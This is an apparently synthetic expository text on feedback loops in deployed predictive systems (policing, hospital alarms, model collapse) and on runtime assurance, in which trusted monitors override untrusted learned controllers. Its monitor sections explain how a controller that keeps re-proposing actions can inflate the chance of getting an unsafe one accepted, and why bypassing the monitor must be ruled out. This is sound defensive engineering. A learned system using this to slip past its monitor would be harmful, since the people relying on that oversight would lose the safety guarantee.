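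That disparity came from the old records alone. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the data for later days. The forecasts for the targeted squares then rose further and further above those for the other squares.

This simulation shows what would follow from the 20% increase, but not that the increase happens. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol also objected that it doesn't forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) adds that the study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force.

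*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with one officer, two districts and an urn containing balls of two colors, one color for each district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

When the districts have equal crime rates, the share of each color settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely, so the split doesn't show that the districts are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with the 11% rate.

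"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, it would typically take about 300,000 recorded crimes across the two districts before the second district got two-thirds of the patrols. Forgetting old records speeds this up, because each new record is then a larger share of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that loses about 1% of its balls each round, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two Oakland districts. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first district, although it had only 56.7% of the incidents.

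Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both match the true rates, the first district's long-run share of patrols, $x$, satisfies

$$x = \frac{3.69(1+x)}{3.69(1+x) + 2.82(2-x)}.$$

The solution is about 60%, much closer to the correct figure. The danger is therefore probably greatest for crimes that residents rarely report. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

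Their correction discards more records from the places that patrols visit more often. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and finds a crime on 10% of the days in each. The records show nine crimes in A and one in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 records for each district, which matches their equal crime rates.

This correction requires the developer to know how likely each patrol was, and it can't recover crimes from a district that patrols never visit. Ensign and colleagues also warn that it may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't reflect the true crime rates. For example, if officers search people more aggressively in district A, the corrected records will still make A look worse.

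### What happened in the field

Patrols can also prevent crime, which the urn model ignores. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured this effect in a US jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to its forecasts, which changed which squares appeared on officers' maps. The software kept computing the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers saw with similar ones they no longer saw.

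Jabri found that putting a square on the map reduced serious property and violent crime there by nearly 30%, or about three crimes per thousand squares per shift. Calls about shots fired rose by just over 0.5 per thousand, which is large compared with the average of 0.49. The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime, since patrols that prevent burglaries lower the next forecast and patrols that lead to more shots-fired calls raise it. Jabri had no data on where officers went, and measured the response to patrols rather than the effect on later forecasts.

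A randomized trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers used PredPol's maps and days when they used an analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reported this result in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, and two of them co-founded PredPol. More importantly, the trial can't show whether bias builds up over time, because crimes from both kinds of day entered the same police records, and any bias that accumulated there could have affected both sets of maps.

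Simpler methods than predictive algorithms may also produce biased feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with two versions of *hot-spot policing*, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. Both approaches produced biased feedback. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of eight settings and the smallest racial gap in police presence in five.

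Semsar and colleagues report that in their simulations PredPol amplified bias faster overall, although one measure of bias changed fastest under a hot-spot method in most settings. By the last day, a hot-spot method that used a longer history was the most accurate in six settings, so a short trial could favor a system that does worse later. In some settings, the extra patrols went to White neighborhoods. The simulated patrols detect crimes but never prevent any, which doesn't fit Jabri's field data.

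Long-run field data may be hard to get. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and Oakland banned predictive policing in January 2021.

### Medical alarms that remove their own evidence

A hospital model might sound an alarm when a patient's predicted risk of kidney injury is above 30%. It predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, doctors treat them early, and only 20 develop the injury. In the new records, patients with the same warning signs therefore show a 20% risk, and a model retrained on those records will not sound the alarm for similar patients. Doctors then stop the early treatment, the risk returns to 40%, and the next retraining brings the alarm back.

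Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of loop using records from 130,000 critical care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The patients were real, but the researchers simulated the effects of the alarms on them, varying how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked.

The models were set to catch 90% of deaths and compared on *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom a model correctly gives no alarm. After one retraining, a mortality model's specificity fell by 9% to 39%. Specificity also fell by 8% to 15% in a new mortality model created after the hospital had begun using a kidney-injury model. Preventing kidney injury can also prevent deaths, so use of the kidney-injury model had changed the new mortality model's training data.

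Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that unintended loops between models and future data can make models worse. Mistaken diagnoses could create such a loop if doctors accept a model's false alarms and record them as real cases, because the next model would learn from those errors.

In the kidney example, the prediction prevents the outcome, but a prediction can also cause the outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

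*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still appear accurate after deployment. For example, suppose half the patients with a certain cancer have fast-growing tumors. With radiotherapy, 60% of these patients die within a year, compared with 40% of the others. A model learns both figures correctly, and doctors stop giving radiotherapy to anyone with a predicted risk above 50% because it looks futile. But radiotherapy had been helping the patients with fast-growing tumors, and without it 80% of them die within a year.

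Deaths rise from 50 to 60 per 100 patients, but the model's *AUC*, a common accuracy score, improves from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, with ties counting as half. Retraining raises the predicted risk for fast-growing tumors to 80%, so doctors keep withholding radiotherapy, and the model is now performatively stable.

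Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is *calibrated* both before and after deployment. A calibrated model's predicted risks match the observed rates, so if it is calibrated both times, using it has not changed the outcomes. The kidney alarm predicted 40% and doctors then saw 20%, so a hospital that insisted on calibration would reject an alarm that worked.

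In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Ibrahim Habli of the University of York took the study as a warning against judging a technology only by its accuracy. Another expert said more complex scenarios still need study.

### Models trained on generated text

Language models learn partly from web pages, and earlier models wrote some of those pages. In a July 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this loop. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. The output got worse over the generations, an effect they called *model collapse*.

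Rare material tends to disappear first. If a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand and a model generates 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The next model in the chain then can't learn it, and neither can any later one.

When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, they saw only minor degradation. In April 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to a 2023 preprint of this work, arguing that new data are usually added to old data instead of replacing them. In their experiments, models trained on all the real and generated data accumulated so far did not collapse.

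The difference is easy to calculate for a simple average. Suppose each round draws a new batch of data centered on the latest estimate, and one batch adds an error with variance $v$. If each batch replaces the last, the variance after $n$ rounds is $nv$. If the developer keeps every batch, the $n$th one moves the average by only $1/n$ of its own error, and the variance is

$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right),$$

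which never exceeds $1.65v$, even though the share of real data shrinks toward zero.

Later work studied conditions closer to practice. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let real and generated data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample, as a developer with a limited budget might. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved for a type of regression that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. In the averaging example, if 1% of the data are off by one unit, the average stays off by 0.01 units however much data the developer collects.

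These results are compatible, because errors can stay bounded without shrinking further. The web is probably closer to accumulation than replacement, since publishing new pages doesn't delete old ones, and developers can filter what they collect. But the results come from theory and controlled experiments. Measuring the effect in a commercial model would be difficult because generated text is often unlabeled.

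### Finding out what caused the drift

EU law requires developers of some systems that keep learning to address feedback loops, which they first have to recognize. A *drift monitor* compares recent data with older data and reports differences. In the kidney example, it would show the injury rate among patients with the warning signs falling from 40% to 20%. The alarm could have caused this drop, but so could healthier patients or a new way of recording kidney injury. If doctors see every alarm, the hospital has no data on what would have happened without the alarms, and a more sensitive monitor wouldn't help identify the cause.

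Data can also change for outside reasons. ACP Internist reports that sepsis alert patterns changed during the first wave of COVID-19, and one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off. A company can also disturb its own data by changing a different product. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, gave figures that were too high from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac say many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun offering flu queries to people who didn't have flu. Retraining may be the right response to an outside change, but in the kidney example it would switch off a useful alarm.

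A *randomized holdout* can separate the causes. The software computes every alarm but hides a random tenth of them from doctors. Suppose the injury rate is now 20% when doctors see the alarm and 30% when they don't. An outside change then accounts for the fall from 40% to 30%, and the alarm accounts for the further fall to 20%. The cases with hidden alarms also provide training data that the alarm hasn't affected.

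A holdout hides some alarms from doctors, so some patients miss a warning that would have helped them. With 1,000 alarms a year, hiding a tenth would lead to about ten avoidable injuries. The 95% margin of error on the difference in injury rates would still be about nine percentage points, barely small enough to detect a difference of ten. Hiding only ten alarms would cause about one avoidable injury, but the margin would be about 29 points. A holdout is easiest to justify while doctors don't know whether the alarm helps. Once they know it does, hiding it is much harder to defend, even though the hospital still needs to watch for drift.

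In policing, the equivalent would be sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places. This would produce records from neighborhoods that the forecasts neglect, but it would take officers away from places where they might prevent more crime and expose other residents to extra police attention.

*Staggered deployment* starts the model at different hospitals on different dates, preferably chosen at random. A pandemic would affect many hospitals at about the same time, while a change caused by the model should follow each hospital's start date. Every hospital eventually gets the model, but patients at the later ones wait longer for any benefit, and the comparison ends when the last hospital starts. To measure the effect of retraining, developers would also have to keep each group's data separate and train a separate successor on each dataset. The Los Angeles trial couldn't do this because it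 alternated maps within the same districts.

With *logged interventions*, the hospital records each prediction, whether a doctor saw it, and what the doctor did next. It doesn't have to withhold anything. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Vaid recommending a system to track people affected by predictions. Such a system would raise privacy concerns. Its data could also mislead, because doctors may treat the sickest patients first for reasons that aren't in the log. Treated patients can then do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment helps.

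Jabri's comparison was more convincing because the log included squares that officers no longer saw, and these were apparently removed for reasons unrelated to local crime trends. A developer could collect similar data by continuing to run the old model after each update without acting on its predictions. The comparison would be informative only where the old and new models disagreed.

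## Runtime assurance: a trusted monitor around an untrusted controller

An engineer who can't prove much about a learned controller can still limit what it does. *Runtime assurance* places a verified monitor between the controller and the plant. The monitor overrides the controller with a simple backup before the system reaches a state where no action could keep it safe. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the backup, and doesn't need to assume anything about how the learned controller behaves.

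Runtime assurance appeals to people who have to certify neural networks. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) explain that neural controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria because they are complex and may keep learning. They consider runtime assurance as a way around the problem.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple *fallback controller* that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor relies on the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe.

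At each check, the untrusted controller proposes an action and the monitor predicts the state the plant would be in at the next check if it took that action. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the monitor allows the action. If not, the fallback controller takes over immediately, while the plant is still in the set. A plant that starts in the set therefore stays safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes.

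The recoverable set depends on both the plant and the fallback controller. Engineers often estimate it with a Lyapunov function for the fallback loop, by finding a contour that lies entirely within the safe states. They can usually verify only part of the true set, so the monitor intervenes earlier than it needs to. Overestimating the set is much worse, because the monitor may then wait until the fallback controller can no longer keep the plant safe.

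Engineers developed Simplex partly so that they could upgrade control software while a plant was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an "upgrade paradox" in systems where several computers vote on each command. If an engineer upgrades one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If the engineer upgrades two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one.

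Simplex allows the controllers to disagree as long as the plant stays within agreed limits. A new controller first runs with its output recorded but unused, and gets control only after that output has settled. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the software while it ran, and reported that control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the same idea to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

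### Stopping a car in time

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller brakes at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 25 \text{ m}.$$

The state consists of the gap and the speed, and the recoverable set contains every state in which the gap is at least $v^2/16$. At 10 m/s, a gap of 6.25 m is enough.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 m between checks, so the monitor has to take over before the gap falls below 27 m. If a check showed 26 m and the monitor waited for the next one, the gap would by then be 24 m, which is too late.

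Now suppose the brakes wear until they can manage only 5 m/s². Stopping takes 40 m, but the monitor still calculates with 8 m/s², so it lets the car get within 27 m of the obstacle. The fallback controller then brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The monitor and the fallback controller are both working as designed, yet at any gap between 27 and 40 m, the monitor accepts a state from which braking can't prevent a crash.

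The engineer could assume worn brakes from the start and make the monitor take over at 42 m. This is safe for both worn and new brakes, but a car with new brakes would lose its learned controller 15 m earlier than necessary. In dense traffic, the learned controller might hardly ever drive.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If the fallback controller starts braking at 27 m, then a tenth of a second later the speed is 19.2 m/s and the gap is 25.04 m. The monitor now requires only 24.96 m, so it could return control, but it would have to take over again at the next check. This rapid switching, called *chattering*, wears out actuators and can destabilize the loop, as the two-tank example showed. Engineers usually prevent it with hysteresis, by returning control only when the plant is well inside the recoverable set.

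### Alternatives to a hard switch

A *control barrier function* lets the engineer correct the controller gradually. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive when the system is safe. At every moment, a filter permits only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h,$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary $h$ can't fall at all. If the inequality always holds, $h$ is never less than $h(0)e^{-at}$, so it can't become negative.

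For the car, let $h$ be the gap minus the stopping distance. If $u$ is the acceleration, the condition becomes

$$u \le 8\left(\frac{a\,h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $a = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, a car at a gap of 45 m may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m it must brake at the full 8 m/s². The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed, so it has no effect on a controller that already brakes early enough.

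A larger $a$ makes the filter less cautious. With $a = 4$, the car may hold 20 m/s until the gap is 30 m. But a noisy sensor then makes the braking jerkier, because a half-metre error in the measured gap changes the permitted acceleration by 0.8 m/s², compared with 0.2 m/s² when $a = 1$.

The guarantee requires that every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. In the car example, full braking always satisfies it. Jäger and colleagues say that finding a function that meets this condition for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators is an open problem, and that conflicting constraints can leave the filter with no permitted action.

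A *predictive safety filter* searches for a backup plan before it allows each action. The plan has to start where the action would leave the plant and end somewhere the plant can safely remain, such as a standstill. If the filter finds a plan, it allows the action and stores the plan. If it doesn't, it carries out the next step of the last plan it stored. The safety guarantee requires a valid plan at the start and a plant that follows the model closely enough for the stored plan to keep working.

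Suppose the gap is 27.3 m and the controller proposes to hold 20 m/s for the next tenth of a second. That leaves 25.3 m, and stopping takes 25 m, so the filter allows it. If the controller instead proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks to 25.29 m and the stopping distance grows to 25.5 m, so the filter rejects it. A monitor that checked only the present gap and speed would have to assume the worst action the controller might take.

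*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) uses runtime checks to remove another requirement of Simplex, that the fallback controller be verified in advance. Engineers could then use a fallback that usually works but is too complicated to prove correct.

For systems with a finite number of states, engineers can build a *shield*. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. A program works backward from the states that break the rule and marks every state from which the controller could not guarantee avoiding them. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes shields that enforce such rules during reinforcement learning.

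For example, a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per move and must never run out of charge away from its charger. If it is three moves away with five units left, it may go one move farther, since it will then have four units for the four moves back. If it is three moves away with only four units left, the shield blocks that move. The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that can happen, such as a blocked aisle that makes the route longer.

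| Method | What makes it too cautious | Computing while it runs | Chattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switch | A proven recoverable set smaller than the true one | Little, if engineers calculate the set in advance | Likely near the boundary without hysteresis |
| Barrier function | A poor choice of $h$, or a small $a$ | A small optimization at each step, which can be slow for some nonlinear plants | Possible near the boundary, especially with noise |
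| Predictive filter | Short plans and large allowances for model error | A search for a plan at each step | Possible when the search alternates between success and failure |
| Shield | Events in the model that can't really happen | Usually a table lookup, after a large calculation that can double with each added yes-or-no variable | Possible between blocked and permitted actions |

Jäger and colleagues chose a hard switch for a small robot because barrier functions can chatter and predicting many possible futures takes too much computing. But a hard switch can also chatter, and computing time depends heavily on the implementation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) reports driving simulations in which its version of Simplex took about 12 milliseconds per step, while a monitor that predicted future states took 0.08 milliseconds.

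Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. This is smoother than switching, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, an even blend steers the vehicle straight into it.

### Tests on pendulums, robots and aircraft

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested Simplex on an inverted pendulum controlled by a small neural network. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an index that was 0 at the upright position and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. When a strong push made the network drive the pendulum toward instability, the fallback controller recovered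 it.

The monitor checked only the present state and skipped the prediction step. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, because one bad command could put the pendulum in an unrecoverable state before the next check. They left it out because computing time was limited and their recoverable set was a cautious estimate, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. This may be reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but without the prediction the guarantee no longer covers a controller that might issue any command.

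Their second system was a rover driving along a corridor. The monitor used laser distance measurements to limit the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s as it got closer, and to stop it if it got closer still. When the researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

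The side zones were smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues argue that these zones are sufficient because the network can't request more than 1 m/s. Their safety argument therefore depends on a property of the network, which was supposed to be untrusted. When they doubled the network's commands to as much as 2 m/s in a simulated attack, the rover still finished the course without a collision, but one run is weak evidence.

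Jäger and colleagues report a much larger gap between proof and practice. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while they deliberately reversed the untrusted controller's steering. The monitor predicted one 50-millisecond step ahead. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the largest deviation was 0.98 m across 1,000 runs of each setup. On the real robot, the same monitor allowed deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 m.

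The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead makes the monitor take over sooner, which leaves room for the resulting errors. With five steps of prediction the robot still broke the limit, with ten it mostly stayed within it, and with fifteen the largest deviation was 0.68 m. The researchers found these figures by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends on testing as well as the proof.

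They then used a twelve-step monitor with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. Apart from interventions at the start and end of the track, the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The monitor left the network in control most of the time, but three runs are too few to estimate how often it might fail.

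Aerospace engineers have tested similar methods on full-size aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes September 2024 flights of a barrier-function system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The system blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits.

This is strong evidence that the method can run on a fast aircraft, and using a determined pilot as the untrusted controller made the test demanding. But 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19% per test, by the same calculation used earlier for the X-15-3's flights.

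A monitor also protects only the property it checks. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty instructions to skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or take routes it couldn't complete with its remaining fuel. Over 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44% of the time both without runtime assurance and with Simplex, which checked only driving safety. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73%. This doesn't mean Simplex failed at driving safety, but an engineer who wants to keep a car out of a restricted area has to include that area in the monitor's rules.

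### What the engineer assumes will stay fixed

These guarantees hold however the learned controller behaves, but they depend on the plant model, the sensing, the fallback controller and the monitor's timing remaining as verified. The worn brakes made the plant model inaccurate. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) describes the same problem with the cart under a pendulum, where damaged wheels add friction and can invalidate the safe region calculated for the original cart. The paper's extended version of Simplex tolerates some physical damage, but relies on sensors and actuators never failing.

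Small sensing errors can use up the margin. If the speedometer reads 20 m/s but the car is moving at 21 m/s, the car needs 27.6 m to stop, so a monitor that takes over at 27 m is too late. The problem is harder when a neural network estimates the gap from camera images, because the trusted monitor then depends on an untrusted component. Nesti and colleagues avoided this by giving the monitor only laser measurements and using the camera only on the neural network's side of the system.

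*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a more elaborate solution for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline, while separate monitors estimate it from GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. The system uses the most reliable estimate to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop. Cofer's team deliberately trained one network only on morning images, and the monitors intervened when it was tested in the afternoon.

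Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduced unnecessary stops on the runway. A stopped aircraft can be a hazard there, so stopping isn't always a safe fallback. Full braking can cause a crash if a truck is following 10 m behind, and stopping a software agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback in the surroundings where it will run. Cofer asks whether they can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for stopping a car on an empty road, but when every safe response requires understanding a complicated scene, the backup may need much of the ability that made the learned component hard to verify.

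Finally, the monitor must finish its calculation on time. If the car's computer stalls for half a second, the car travels 10 m without a check, which is five times the allowance in the example. Nesti and colleagues ran the monitor and the neural network in isolated parts of the same computer, so a fault on the network's side could not delay the monitor. The pendulum's monitor also checked that the network was still producing new commands, since the full loop took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4 available. Across 81,749 decisions, Jäger and colleagues measured an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision and a maximum of 4.13. The maximum is well within the robot's 50-millisecond period, but a measured maximum doesn't rule out a longer delay, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

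## When a runtime guarantee survives a changed controller or a changed plant

If a safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback controller, a developer should be able to retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing the argument. But some monitors don't meet the conditions this requires, and it doesn't help when the plant changes.

### Why repeated proposals raise the risk

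A learned controller may make several proposals before it acts. For example, a driving program might generate ten maneuvers and carry out the first one its monitor accepts. Suppose the monitor tests each maneuver separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If all ten are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

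With 50 unsafe proposals, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is 92%. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call this *selection inflation*. Any controller that tries again after a refusal can cause it, even without malicious intent. The chance depends on how the monitor's errors are related. Ten tries are no riskier than one if the monitor makes the same mistake about every proposal, but the chance for ten is 50% if its errors never coincide.

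A new controller can make the system less safe even if the monitor stays the same. If the old controller made two proposals per step and the new one makes 50, the chance that the monitor accepts an unsafe action when all the proposals are unsafe rises from about 10% to 92%.

### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor compute a set of permitted actions, and that engineers limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. They call this property *setwise soundness*. The system carries out a proposal only if the set contains it, so the risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal can't exceed the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. The worst possible controller has access to the plant's true state and proposes an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, which makes the two probabilities equal. A limit on this risk that holds for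 every controller therefore requires setwise soundness.

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s and its radar measures the gap ahead to within half a metre. A reading of 27.8 m means the true gap is at least 27.3 m. With the brakes and the ten checks per second of the earlier example, the car can safely accelerate at up to about 1.17 m/s² until the next check. The monitor permits any acceleration up to that limit, so the controller can make a thousand proposals without adding risk, provided the radar error stays within half a metre and the braking model is right.

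The guarantee also needs a *no-bypass* condition, which means that every proposal must go through the monitor and the controller has no other connection to the actuators. The controller's own reports may shrink the permitted set, but they must not enlarge it unless the guarantee holds whatever the controller reports. Under these conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that for any controller

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

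Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimated range during the run, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the monitor miscalculates the permitted set at check $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the engineers' proof about the plant and the fallback controller.

At ten checks a second, an hour's driving involves 36,000 checks, so even a one-in-a-million chance of miscalculation in each adds 3.6 percentage points to the bound. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend computing the set by a fixed rule that always gives a correct set for the estimated range, which makes every $\varepsilon_t$ zero. All the statistical risk then comes from the estimate. Engineers can easily understate that risk. If the state has 13 parts with independent errors and each part has its own 95% interval, all 13 intervals are right only about 51% of the time.

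The bound doesn't depend on the learned controller, so it still holds if a developer replaces the controller during a run. A bad controller only makes the fallback take over more often. But frequent emergency braking wears out the brakes, so $\eta$ has to cover the wear that any controller might cause. The theorem doesn't include a method for obtaining such an $\eta$ or for deciding which actions are safe.

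The paper is an early draft (version 0.5) and reports no experiments. The central proof is short and follows mostly from the definitions, so the main uncertainty is whether real systems can meet its assumptions.

### When two states look the same

A monitor can also fail because its sensors can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose that holding speed is safe on a dry road and unsafe on an icy one. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the monitor's set contains an unsafe action on ice, and $\beta$ the chance that it refuses to let the car hold its speed on a dry road. Wan and colleagues prove that

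$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\delta$ measures how well the monitor's data separate the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If sensor readings can't distinguish ice from a dry road and the engineer allows a 1% risk on ice, the monitor must block at least 99% of the car's attempts to hold its speed on a dry road. With $\delta = 0.5$, it must still block at least 49%. Better software can't lower this limit, and neither can more measurements of the same kind if they look identical on both surfaces.

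The system can still operate safely if engineers rule out ice in advance, or if the monitor permits only actions that are safe on both surfaces. If no such actions exist, the system has to use a fallback that engineers have verified for both. Wan and colleagues add probabilities to a yes-or-no version of this limit, which they acknowledge control theorists already knew.

### Barrier functions that adapt

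The monitor in the previous section failed when the brakes wore because it kept using the original braking strength. An *adaptive control barrier function* lets a safety filter update some parameters of its plant model while it runs. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, developed one from the Lyapunov proof for adaptive control, which shows that the state stays bounded but not that it stays safe.

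In one of their examples, the plant is $dx/dt = \theta + u$, where $\theta$ is an unknown constant push and $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate of $\theta$, and define

$$h = 1 - x^2 - \frac{(\theta-\hat\theta)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

If the controller uses $u = -\hat\theta$ and updates its estimate by $d\hat\theta/dt = 2\gamma x$, the unknown terms cancel and $h$ stays constant. So if $h$ starts at zero or above, $1-x^2$ never becomes negative, and $x$ stays in the safe range even if the estimate never becomes accurate.

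The engineer must know how wrong the first estimate could be and choose $\gamma$ accordingly. If $x$ starts at zero and the estimate may be off by 2, $\gamma$ must be at least 2, and at that value $x$ just reaches 1 in the worst case. With $\gamma = 8$ it reaches only 0.5, but with $\gamma = 1$ it reaches 1.41. Safety therefore requires a minimum speed of adaptation, but lags in a real plant limit how fast the controller can safely adapt, and for some plants that limit may be below the minimum.

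An ordinary barrier function lets the plant approach the safety boundary gradually. Taylor and Ames show that the same relaxed rule can make $x$ oscillate beyond the safe range here. Under the current estimate, their stricter rule never lets the safety margin shrink. Applied everywhere, that rule would prevent a car from closing in on traffic far ahead, so they use a barrier function that stays constant until the car is near the safety boundary.

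A cruise-control simulation tested this with initial friction estimates that were ten times too high. A non-adaptive barrier controller broke the following-distance limit, but the adaptive versions kept to it. However, the controller that combined adaptive safety with adaptive speed control could exceed its normal force limits when necessary, whereas real brakes have a maximum force.

The theorem doesn't directly cover worn brakes, because it assumes engineers know how strongly the control signal affects the plant. It also assumes the unknown parameters stay constant. In the example with $\gamma = 2$, suppose the estimate is exactly right and $x$ is 0.9 when the push suddenly changes by 2. Then $x$ reaches about 1.35, well outside the safe range.

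Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) handles unknown effects that the control signal can't cancel directly, using a family of barrier functions that covers every possible model and adjusting the adaptation gain during operation. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) reports a safety proof that holds for bounded parameters without persistent excitation and with limited measurement error. The unknown parameters must still enter the equations linearly, and the method was tested only in simulation.

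### Learning how large the disturbance can be

Engineers often can't express their uncertainty about a plant as a few unknown constants. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) instead treat the difference between the model and the real plant as an unknown disturbance that can vary from state to state. They estimate it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts values between measurements and gives an uncertainty range for each prediction.

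The framework then calculates the recoverable set by solving a game against an opponent that can choose any disturbance in that range. Its *safety function* $V$ gives the smallest margin the plant would reach if the controller and the opponent both played optimally. The learned controller can take any action while $V$ is positive, but when $V$ reaches zero, the framework overrides it with the safest available action.

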